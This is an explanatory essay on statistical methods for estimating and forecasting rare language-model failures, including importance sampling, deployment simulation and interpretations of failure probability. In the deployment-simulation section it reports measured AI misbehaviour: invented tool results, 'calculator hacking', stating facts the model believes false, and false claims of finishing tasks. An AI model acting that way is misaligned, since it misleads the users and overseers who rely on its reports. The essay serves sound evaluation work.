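Although the estimate is right on average, a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, with probabilities of 0.9 in a million and 0.1 in a million, so p(x) is still one in a million. The altered model produces the rarer failure half the time, but the more common one only once in 10,000 answers. In about 90% of samples of 1,000 answers, the more common failure never appears and the estimate is about 0.1 in a million, a tenth of the true value. In most of the others, it appears once with a very large weight, and the estimate is about nine times the true value. The evaluator usually sees about 500 failures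 with identical weights, so the estimate looks very precise even when it is wrong.

The difficulty is therefore to make failures common without changing which failures are most likely. Angell and colleagues altered the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, the intermediate results of its calculations. They found these numbers by comparing the activations for safe and unsafe examples. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But they needed examples of the failure to build the altered model, and these are hard to get when the failure is very rare.

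### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the altered model with a separate signal. If the failure is that a certain word appears, for instance, the signal is the probability that the model gives to that word at each step, which is informative even when the sampler never picks it. The training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of answers from the current version of the model, starting with the original.
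2. Change the weights slightly to increase the signal, with a penalty for moving the token probabilities away from the original ones.
3. Adjust the penalty. If a few answers have much larger importance weights than the rest, increase it, and otherwise relax it.
4. After 300 rounds, stop training, draw fresh answers and apply the formula above.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million weights, and on a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. They estimated the probabilities of 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. The events, which stood in for real failures, included an answer containing a particular token, containing three particular tokens, or scoring above a threshold on a profanity classifier.

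They chose such simple events because they needed to know the correct probabilities. For single tokens, they generated about a million ordinary answers and, in each one, added up the probability the model assigned to the token at each step until it appeared. If that probability is one in ten billion at each of ten steps, the answer contributes one in a billion, whether or not the token ever appears. This gave reference values with typical errors of about 1%, even for the rarest tokens.

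For ten events in 50-token answers from GPT-2, each with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method typically needed about 1,100 answers to come within a factor of ten of the reference value 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training the altered model takes a lot of computing time, but even with training included, the method used roughly 950 times less computing time than ordinary sampling. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 15 of the reference value. This is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not from one in three million.

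The method's advantage shrinks for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, it cut computing time by at most a factor of 11. The method is not worth using for common events. Estimating the probability of one sequence of tokens that appeared about 2.6 times in 1,000 answers took about 60 times as much computing as ordinary sampling, because nearly all of the computing went into training. The results were also weaker for Gemma-2 than for GPT-2, possibly because Gemma-2 has a larger vocabulary. This suggests that the method may work less well on current models, which are far larger than either.

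Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect a group of failing answers that the altered model has missed. This matters more for realistic failures than for single words. For example, an evaluator estimating how often an agent destroys important data could use the probability of a delete command as the signal. If the original model more often destroys data by overwriting it, the estimate will usually be much too low.

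### Weighted ensembles and extrapolation

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and choose which partial answers to continue. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few tokens. Ninety-eight look harmless and two look as if they could lead to a failure. The evaluator continues 50 answers from each group, dropping some of the harmless-looking ones and copying the risky ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so each harmless-looking answer now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each risky one 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the risky answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

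The estimate is right on average no matter how badly the evaluator sorts the answers, but bad sorting makes it noisier. In one test, a small story-writing model continued a prompt with a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 answers, ordinary sampling would find no toxic story 84% of the time. The best way of sorting, which began with the model's internal activations and later switched to a toxicity score, was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Sorting by the score alone was less than half as efficient, and sorting at random was worse still. Even the best method gave noisy estimates, which averaged 1.29 in 100,000 with a spread of 2.00 in 100,000.

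A factor of two is much smaller than the savings from Iterative Unalignment, although the events were also much less rare. But the weighted ensemble needs no training, and the evaluator can change the definition of failure afterwards. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold and reusing the old answers. At the lowest threshold, the estimates that began with internal activations were still within about 2% of the reference value. Two methods that steer the model towards failures, including the one by Angell and colleagues, were off by about 60% because they had steered it towards the old definition.

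A third approach uses a less safe variant of the model, such as one without its safety training. The evaluator blends the two models' logits in different proportions, measures the failure rate of blends that fail often, and extends the trend to the original model. Suppose blends with 60%, 70% and 80% of the original fail in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of answers. The rate falls tenfold with each additional 10 percentage points of the original, so the original should fail about once in 100,000 answers.

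Extrapolation takes little compute if a suitable variant already exists, but the trend may not continue. The original model and the variant may also fail in different ways. If the original's most likely failure is to invent a drug dose, while the variant mostly recommends the wrong drug, the blends will mainly show how quickly wrong recommendations disappear. Importance sampling and weighted ensembles both get closer to the true p(x) as the number of answers grows, but extrapolation may not, because more answers only make the estimate of the line more precise.

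### Probabilities of failures that nobody has seen

The rarest event Yang and colleagues report for Gemma-2 is a ten-token answer containing the token "meio", Portuguese for "half". Their reference value for its probability is 1.08 in a billion, with a typical error of 1.3%. They calculated this from about a million ordinary answers, which had only a 0.1% chance of containing "meio" even once. The finite frequency of the event in those answers was therefore almost certainly zero, but the answers still provided a good estimate of its probability.

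On a propensity reading, the probability belongs to the weights, prompt and sampling rule, which is why the researchers could measure it by examining that set-up instead of waiting for outcomes. Importance sampling is similar, because the failures come from a different model and are evidence about the original only when combined with the original's token probabilities.

A frequentist can accept these calculations too. Von Mises's theory allows us to derive the frequency of one kind of result from the frequencies of others, and a frequentist can treat each token probability as the limiting frequency with which the sampler would pick that token. But a frequentist will call the final number a probability of failure only if the frequency of failures in a long enough run of the real system would match it.

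This demand is useful because the deployed system may not sample as the calculation assumes. If it uses top-p sampling and the evaluator left that out of the calculation, the true probability of "meio" could be exactly zero. If it uses 32-bit seeds, only about five of them are likely to produce "meio", and by chance the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.1 in a billion.

An evaluator can check the method on prompts that fail more often, where it isn't necessary to run one prompt 100 billion times. Suppose the method estimates p(x) at one in 10,000 for each of 100 prompts. Running each prompt 10,000 times on the real system should produce about 100 failures in total, and probably between 80 and 120. A total of 105 would give the evaluator good reason to trust the method at one in 10,000, while 300 would mean that something is wrong with the method or the system. Trusting the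 method at one in a billion still requires assuming that the altered model includes every important way the real system can fail, and no practical number of ordinary runs can test that.

Even a perfect estimate of p(x) applies only to the exact wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings could change the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. A model measured to fail once in a million tries on one prompt may therefore fail once in 10,000 when a customer phrases the same request slightly differently.

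## Measuring the failure rate over a population of prompts

Customers word their requests in millions of ways, and no evaluator can measure p(x) for all of them. A company that wants a single failure rate can instead draw prompts at random from the prompt distribution, sample one answer to each with a fresh seed, and divide the number of failures by the number of prompts. This estimate is right on average for Models A, B and C because it accounts for the randomness of both the prompts and the sampler. It also works for a model whose sampler is deterministic.

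### Random prompts, deterministic model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC, a research group that works on AI alignment, studied small models at temperature zero. Each model read a random prompt and produced one token. Wu and Hilton wanted to know how often this would be a particular token t:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]$$

Here D is the prompt distribution and M(x) is the token the model produces after the prompt x. If we call t a failure, p(x) is 1 for the prompts that lead to t and 0 for the rest, as with Model B. The frequency theory fits this case well because the failure probability is the share of prompts drawn from D that lead to t. If a program keeps drawing fresh prompts, failures should occur at that rate in the long run.

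Wu and Hilton used eight prompt distributions, such as strings of unrelated English words or random hexadecimal digits. For each one, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about as much computation as running 65,000 prompts, which would usually not produce the chosen token even once. They got the correct probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts. The rarest tokens should appear only about four times in that many prompts, which is barely enough.

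The most accurate methods used importance sampling, applied here to prompts instead of answers. They beat activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and calculates how often that distribution would produce t. ARC still considers extrapolation promising, because importance sampling has to find at least one failing prompt. A cryptographic hash, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input with a given output. If a model computed one, searching for a failing prompt would be hopeless, but the probability of each output would be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

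*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a different rule for scoring such estimates. ARC's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens because it had found no failing prompt. ARC avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with constants fitted to the correct probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's rule gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero and needs no such adjustment. It also lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

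The best method depended on the relative penalty for overestimates and underestimates. When the penalties were about equal, a new method from Parulekar and Liu did best on two of the three model sizes and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, ARC's main extrapolation method did better than the new one, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator therefore has to decide which error is worse before picking a method.

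### Three measures of risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied prompts that more closely resemble real attacks on a chatbot, and their models could fail on a prompt some of the time. They call p(x) the elicitation probability of a query and use it to define three measures of risk for n prompts from the same distribution:

- The worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among the n prompts.
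- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts in the distribution whose p(x) is above a chosen threshold.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n prompts once, which is $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p(x_i))$.

Models A, B and C have the same average failure rate, but they differ on two of these measures.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
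| Worst-query risk, 1,000 prompts | 1 in a million | 0 (99.9% likely), otherwise 1 | 1 in 1,000 (63% likely), otherwise 0 |
| Worst-query risk, 1 million prompts | 1 in a million | 1 (63% likely), otherwise 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 1 in 2 | 0 | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 1 in 2,000 | 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average aggregate risk, 1,000 prompts | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
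| Average aggregate risk, 1 million prompts | 63% | 63% | 63% |

The last two rows are averages over the prompts that the evaluator might draw. They are the same for all three models because an unseen prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a failure in each. If each use draws a fresh prompt, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − r)^n, where r is the average failure rate. For a particular set of a million drawn prompts, Model B's risk of at least one failure is either 0% or 100%, while Model C's is usually between 62% and 64%.

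The average rate is therefore enough for a company that only wants to know whether a failure will happen this month, if its prompts are independent. The worst-query risk matters more if somebody is looking for a prompt to exploit, since one bad prompt makes Model B fail every time.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

A test of a thousand prompts will usually miss the riskiest prompt in a million. Jones and colleagues try to forecast its failure probability from the riskiest prompts in the test. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They found that for large n it roughly follows a power law:

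$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

The constants c and k are estimated from the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a p(x) of at least 10^-8 and the riskiest prompt has a p(x) of 10^-4. Increasing n tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, has halved the exponent from -8 to -4. If the pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a p(x) of about 10^-2, and the riskiest in 100,000 should cause a failure one time in ten. A test in which nearly every answer was harmless can therefore be used to predict that a larger deployment will include a prompt that often causes failures.

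The forecast needs accurate values of p(x) even when they are tiny. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They tested Claude models from 2024, using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic.

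Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst-query risk across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the others missed badly. Forecasts of the behaviour frequency were more accurate, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test prompts instead of a line to the top ten, was off by a factor of at least 2,000 on that measure.

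Calculating the probability of one exact wording misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would fail in more than half of its answers.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict the temperature further down. This works only if the temperature changes smoothly. Similarly, forecasting from prompts works only if the distribution contains milder versions of the worst ones. Model B has none, so a test of 900 prompts would almost certainly find p(x) = 0 for every prompt tested and leave nothing to extrapolate. With Model C, the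 same test has a 41% chance of missing every risky prompt. Real models probably behave more smoothly than either, but the experiments only checked forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, which a company can't do before release.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses recent conversations with an earlier model as the closest available substitute for future prompts. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from these conversations and have the new model answer them. Another model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of failure, such as harassment or lying about tools. The share of replies with a failure is the forecast. After release, they run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations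 with four GPT-5 models.

The main test was GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which OpenAI publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across these forecasts and retrospective ones for earlier models.

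Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of failure | Forecast | Rate of previous model (GPT-5.2) | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicates are false | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
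| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error for this model. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. But it was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a company most needs to know about before release.

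OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so the failure rates of Models A, B and C would all be below that limit. In 200,000 replies, a one-in-a-million failure has an 18% chance of appearing, and if it did appear, the estimated rate would be at least five times too high.

The search for new kinds of failure is less sensitive, in that the lowest rate it can detect is higher. The researchers looked through about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They assumed in advance that there were at most ten new kinds and that their search would notice any that occurred ten times or more. These assumptions let them rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000.

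The simulation also collects only one reply per prompt. This is an efficient way to estimate the average failure rate, but it can't show whether the failures come from a few very risky prompts or from a small risk on every prompt.

### Imperfect simulations and changing prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because customers start sending different prompts. Williams and colleagues measured the error from simulation by having GPT-5.4 redo replies in conversations from its own deployment and comparing the failure rates with those of the original replies. They measured the effect of changing prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in GPT-5.2's older conversations with its simulated replies in the newer ones.

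The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from the public service, a mismatch they have since fixed. On a propensity interpretation, they had measured the tendency of a slightly different sampling set-up.

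Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files, websites and other programs that keep changing. In a separate test on OpenAI's internal coding agents, a language model imitated the tools, using the original code and records of earlier tool calls. Another model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

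Changing prompts caused smaller errors in this study, but GPT-5.4 came out only a few months after GPT-5.2, and people probably used the two in similar ways. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For six kinds of failure that mostly concern agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Few people gave chatbots long tasks with tools in 2023, so the old conversations contain few prompts that could trigger these failures.

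Failure rates also changed while a single model was in service, so a rate measured in one week may not hold in the next. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical kind of failure varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes in users' prompts may explain only part of this variation, because OpenAI was updating the models' hidden instructions during the same period.

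### A made-to-order prompt distribution

An evaluator can keep the prompt distribution fixed by defining an artificial one and using it for every model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RARETRAP. A program draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens, using the internal token representations of a second language model, the surrogate. The strings need not make sense. Anyone with the surrogate and the conversion rule can draw from the same distribution.

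RARETRAP searches in stages for two rare failures that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. In a test of NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 637 tokens. RARETRAP then varied the prompts behind those answers, and the longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,267 tokens. After another round of variation, 93% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%. Such estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases where the researchers compared them.

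The 0.93% came from a distribution based on a small Qwen model. With Nemotron Nano as its own surrogate, 54.5% of its answers reached 20,000 tokens. Changing the surrogate can also change how two models compare. With one surrogate, a newer Nemotron and Qwen3.8-27B fell into endless repetition about equally often, on 5.7% and 5.0% of prompts. With another, the rates were 0.61% and 0.088%, so the newer Nemotron was about seven times as likely to fail.

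The open-weight models always chose the most likely token, so these differences come entirely from the prompts. Eshra and colleagues conclude that changing the surrogate changes the quantity being measured, and they warn against reading any of the figures as a failure rate in real use. A frequentist would say much the same about every failure rate, because each is relative to a particular reference class. RARETRAP defines its reference class unusually explicitly, but a model's responses to random strings are not a sound basis for choosing a law firm's chatbot.

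### Failures that concentrate on a few inputs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied how failures are spread over prompts. The title refers to systems that work 99.999% of the time. The researchers varied the names, objects and numbers in nine school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They gave these to three small models and found that one number in a problem could account for most of a model's errors. The last column below compares the failure rate on prompts with that number to the rate on the problem's other versions.

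| Model | Number in the problem | Share of versions | Share of failures | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water in a recipe's ratio | 6.7% | 86% | 86 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 3.2% | 82% | 137 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A field with an area of 35 | 11.1% | 81% | 34 times |

The same mistakes often recurred. The Qwen model tended to convert the cup of water into teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. The gpt-oss model repeatedly calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

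These are the study's most striking cases, and its definition of failure makes errors look more concentrated than they are in single answers. The models answered each problem several times, and a failure meant that the most common answer was wrong or tied. With 16 answers, a prompt that gets a wrong answer 10% of the time would fail this vote at most once in about 16,000 tries, while one that gets the same wrong answer 60% of the time would fail about 86% of the time. Voting therefore removes most scattered errors and keeps consistent ones. Kim and colleagues found that failures became more concentrated as the number of votes increased. They also found exceptions, such as a problem about popcorn that the Gemini model failed 2.6% of the time, with failures spread much more evenly over the different numbers.

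It is hard to say how far the pattern extends beyond small models and school maths. Broadwater and Broadwater tested harmful requests, counting single answers, and also found that some prompts were much riskier than others. Neither study shows how the failures of a current frontier model are spread over real traffic. OpenAI could find out by replaying each message many times, though this would be expensive for rare failures.

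If failures are concentrated, the average failure rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. For example, if the share of ball problems that involve 2/7 rose from 3.2% to 6.5%, the gpt-oss model's overall failure rate on ball problems would increase by about 80%, even though the model hadn't changed.

### When one failure makes another more likely

Failures can be concentrated in a few prompts and still be independent, as long as the evaluator draws a fresh prompt each time. In real traffic, however, customers resend prompts and agents retry failed tasks, so failures may not be independent.

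If 10,000 customers each send their own prompt 100 times, the expected number of failures across those million uses is still one for all three models.

| Model | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 1.6 |
| B | 1.0% | 100 |
| C | 61% | 1.6 |

With Model B, the company will probably see no failures. If it does see any, there will usually be 100, all from one customer. Anyone who treated these failures as independent draws would conclude that the model fails about 100 times per million uses.

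Statisticians can correct for this if they know how strongly two answers to the same prompt are correlated. If each prompt occurs m times and the correlation is ρ, the variance of the number of failures is larger than for independent uses by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The correlation is 0 for Model A, 1 for Model B and about 0.001 for Model C. With 100 uses per prompt, the factor is 1 for Model A, 100 for Model B and 1.1 for Model C. A million uses of Model B are therefore as informative about its failure rate as 10,000 independent ones. Model C's failures are concentrated on a thousandth of all prompts, but treating its uses as independent causes little error because it rarely fails twice in 100 tries even on a risky prompt. With 10,000 uses per prompt, its factor would be 11, and the margin of error from the usual formulas would be far too narrow.

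Failures in a log can share a cause even after exact duplicates are removed. One customer may ask about 35 hectares of mangoes and another about 35 hectares of apples, and the model could fail on both prompts for the same reason. An evaluator who sees several failures in a log should therefore look for a shared cause before treating them as separate evidence about the rate.

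## What one observed failure shows under each reading

Suppose a company claims that its model fails at most once per million uses. A customer then reports a bad answer, and an engineer reads it and confirms the failure. The engineer's check matters because, at such low failure rates, most of the answers an automated judge flags may be false alarms. Whether this one failure refutes the claim depends on which reading of the rate the company intended and, for most readings, on how many other prompts the model has answered.

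### What follows by logic alone

On the finite frequency reading, the claim is about the share of the model's actual uses that fail before the company retires it. One failure refutes the claim if the model is retired before its millionth use. For example, if it is retired after 400,000 prompts and one failure, its final failure rate is 2.5 per million.

If the model stays in service, the claim may still come true, because another 600,000 good answers would bring the rate down to exactly one per million. Model A has a 55% chance of giving that many without another failure. The company could also reach that number by asking the model for the capital of France 600,000 times. Customers would rightly object that those uses shouldn't count, so the original claim should specify its reference class.

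A model can have an average failure rate of exactly one in a million and still fail more often than the company promised. Over 50 million uses, Model A has a 46% chance of failing more than 50 times. For a 95% chance of at most one failure in the first million uses, a model needs an average failure rate of about one in 2.8 million.

One failure has no effect on a limiting frequency, because any finite record is compatible with any limit. If a model fails only on use 400,000, its failure rate after n uses is 1/n from then on, which falls to one in a million at the millionth use and keeps approaching zero. So on the frequency reading, a failure rate of zero doesn't mean that the model can't fail. The limit can be zero even if the failures never stop, as long as they become rare quickly enough. For example, a model that failed on uses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would fail 20 times in the first million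 uses and ten more times by the billionth.

On a single-case reading, the failure proves that p(x) is above zero for that prompt and those settings. This is because the sampler never picks a token with a probability of zero, and a limit on answer length leaves the model only finitely many possible answers. The same inference doesn't hold for every random process. A dart has to land somewhere on the board, although each exact point may have a probability of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether only events with a positive probability can happen.

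The failure guarantees only that p(x) is at least the probability of the particular answer the customer received. For an answer of a hundred tokens, this minimum could easily be about 5 × 10^-53. If we instead define p(x) as a share of seeds, one failing 32-bit seed makes the minimum one in 4.3 billion. Both figures are far below one in a million, so the company's claim could be true even of this prompt, although a claim that the model *never* fails on it would be false.

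If we treat the model as a function of the prompt and the seed, the failure proves that this prompt always fails with this seed, but it doesn't show how often the prompt fails with other seeds.

### When a statistical rule rejects the claim

A long-run propensity to fail at most once per million uses is logically compatible with one failure or a thousand. Popper therefore held that a probability claim needs a rule of rejection, which states in advance what results would count against it. Under one common rule, a claim is rejected if results at least as bad as those observed would have a probability below 5% if the claim were true. For one failure, this is the probability of at least one failure in n uses at the claimed rate, which is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

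| Uses | Chance of at least one failure at 1 per million | Chance of at least one failure at 10 per million | Exactly one failure: probability at 10 per million ÷ probability at 1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 4.1 |
| 400,000 | 33% | 98% | 0.27 |
| 1 million | 63% | over 99.99% | 0.0012 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | practically 100% | practically 0 |

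The 5% rule rejects the claim if the model fails within roughly its first 51,000 uses. It doesn't reject the claim after one failure in 400,000 uses, but that record refutes the finite-frequency claim if the company has retired the model.

The number of uses matters because good answers are evidence too. The last column compares the company's claimed rate with one ten times as high. In 1,000 uses, exactly one failure is about ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it is evidence against the company's claim. In 400,000 uses, exactly one failure is nearly four times as likely at the claimed rate, because a model that failed ten times per million would probably have failed more than once by then. A single failure supports the higher rate below about 256,000 uses and the claimed rate above that, so someone who hears only that the model failed once can't tell which rate the failure supports.

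All the statistical readings need the 9.5% figure. For a limiting frequentist, it is the share of batches of 100,000 uses that contain at least one failure. A single-case theorist gets the same percentage if the uses are independent.

The number can also be misleading if somebody counts the uses only because the model failed. If many testers each run Model A until its first failure and then report one failure divided by the number of uses, their reports will average about 14 per million, although the true rate is one per million. About one tester in a thousand sees a failure in the first thousand uses and reports a rate of at least 1,000 per million, which pulls up the average. The same thing can happen when a failure makes the news, because good answers don't get news coverage.

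Applying the rule repeatedly raises the chance of wrongly rejecting the claim. With the same 5% threshold, an engineer rejects the claim at the second failure if it comes within the first 355,000 uses, and at the third if it comes within the first 818,000. An engineer who applies the rule at each of the first three failures has about an 11% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim for Model A.

The table shows what follows from one failure in 400,000 uses on each reading.

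| Reading | What the failure establishes | Does it refute "at most one per million"? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite frequency | The rate so far is 2.5 per million | Yes, if the company has retired the model; otherwise later uses will decide |
| Limiting frequency | Nothing about the limit, which could even be zero | No |
| Long-run propensity | Nothing by logic alone | No by the 5% rule, but a failure in the first 51,000 uses would lead to rejection |
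| Single-case propensity | p(x) is above zero for this prompt and these settings | No, because p(x) could still be below one in a million |
| Function of prompt and seed | This prompt always fails with this seed | No, because the claim covers other prompts and seeds |

### What the failure suggests about the prompt

One failure is often better evidence about the prompt than about the average failure rate. Risky prompts are more common among failures than among all uses, just as large families are over-represented if you ask schoolchildren how many siblings they have. Suppose each prompt x makes up a share D(x) of traffic, and the average failure rate is r. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a failure came from x is D(x)p(x)/r. Averaging p(x) with these weights gives its expected value on the prompt that failed:

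$$E[p(x)\mid \text{failure}]=\sum_x \frac{D(x)\,p(x)}{r}\,p(x)=\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

Here E is the average over all traffic. The expression is also the chance that the model fails again on a rerun of the same prompt with a fresh seed.

| Model | E[p] | E[p²] | Expected p(x) given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| B | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1 |
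| C | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000,000 | 1/1,000 |

The expected value is never lower than the average failure rate r, because it equals r + Var(p(x))/r. It equals r only if all prompts are equally risky, as with Model A.

We can't tell from the failure which of the three models we have, because each had the same one-in-a-million chance of failing on a prompt drawn from traffic. If we thought the three equally likely beforehand, we still should, and we should put the chance that the prompt fails again at about one in three, almost entirely because the model might be B. Rerunning the prompt is a good way to check whether it is B.

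Real data suggest that the increase can be large. We can fit a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to Broadwater and Broadwater's results from asking Qwen 2.5 7B each harmful request five times. The fitted curve predicts that about 1,460 prompts would fail at least once in 150 tries, close to the 1,554 that did. It also gives an expected p(x) of about 66% given a failure, nearly nine times the average of 7.5%. This ratio may not hold for failures that happen once in a million uses, since harmful requests are a small and unusual part of real traffic.

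The expected value may also be far from the failure probability of every prompt. Suppose half of a model's failures are scattered over all prompts, as with Model A, and the other half come from prompts that always fail, as with Model B. The expected p(x) given a failure is then about 50%, although each prompt fails either almost never or always.

The formula also assumes that the failing prompt came from traffic. If a security tester tried 10,000 wordings before finding one that caused a failure, D(x) has to describe the tester's attempts instead.

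### Does anybody mean the finite frequency?

Some people who quote a failure rate mean the final tally, although an engineer might object that nobody does and that a claim about a finite frequency is therefore too easy to refute. The Encyclopedia notes that statisticians and other scientists often assume finite frequentism, sometimes without stating it. A contract could also promise at most one failure per million uses in each calendar month. One failure in a month with 400,000 uses would then breach the contract, whatever the model's tendency to fail. This would happen to Model A in 33% of such months, so the company would often have to pay for a breach caused only by bad luck.

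A developer who announces a failure rate on the day of release usually means how often the model *would* fail, and treats the log as a measurement of that rate. The Encyclopedia makes a similar point about thermometers: we want to be able to say that a frequency, like a thermometer reading, was misleading. An engineer who blames one failure in 400,000 uses on bad luck also treats the log as a measurement, because the excuse makes sense only if the model's failure rate can differ from the rate in the log.

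This concedes a good deal to propensity theory. The engineer could define the rate as the frequency in an endless series of hypothetical uses, but the Encyclopedia remarks that frequentists who do this have abandoned empiricism. The engineer would then have to return to Popper's generating conditions to explain why the model would fail about once in a million of those uses.

The concession does not commit the engineer to a single-case theory. An engineer can accept that the repeatable set-up has a tendency to produce a certain frequency, as Gillies does, without assigning a probability to the next answer. Some critics think that Popper's early version reduces to von Mises's theory, because it explains a propensity by the limiting frequency that the propensity tends to produce. If they are right, the engineer has accepted little more than a change in terminology.

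David Lewis's best-system account of chance, developed in 1994, also offers a way to reject the final tally without accepting propensities. Lewis had already argued that the laws of nature belong to whichever true theory of the world best combines simplicity with strength, or informativeness. For theories that include probabilities, he added a third virtue, fit, which increases with the probability the theory gives to the actual history of the world. On this account, the chances are the probabilities in the theory that does best overall. They depend only on what actually happens, as finite frequencies do, but they don't have to match any particular tally.

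A theory with a failure rate of 2.5 per million gives a 37% probability of exactly one failure in 400,000 uses, while a theory with a rate of one per million gives 27%. The first theory fits slightly better, but the second could easily be the better theory overall if its rate follows from something simple and general, such as the softmax formula together with the assumption that servers pick seeds evenly. Barry Loewer argues that best-system chances can include probabilities for the starting conditions of a deterministic process, and a seed is a starting condition. On the best-system account, a single failure would hardly ever change the chance. An evaluator would still estimate p(x) by the same methods as a propensity theorist.

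### The false police tip

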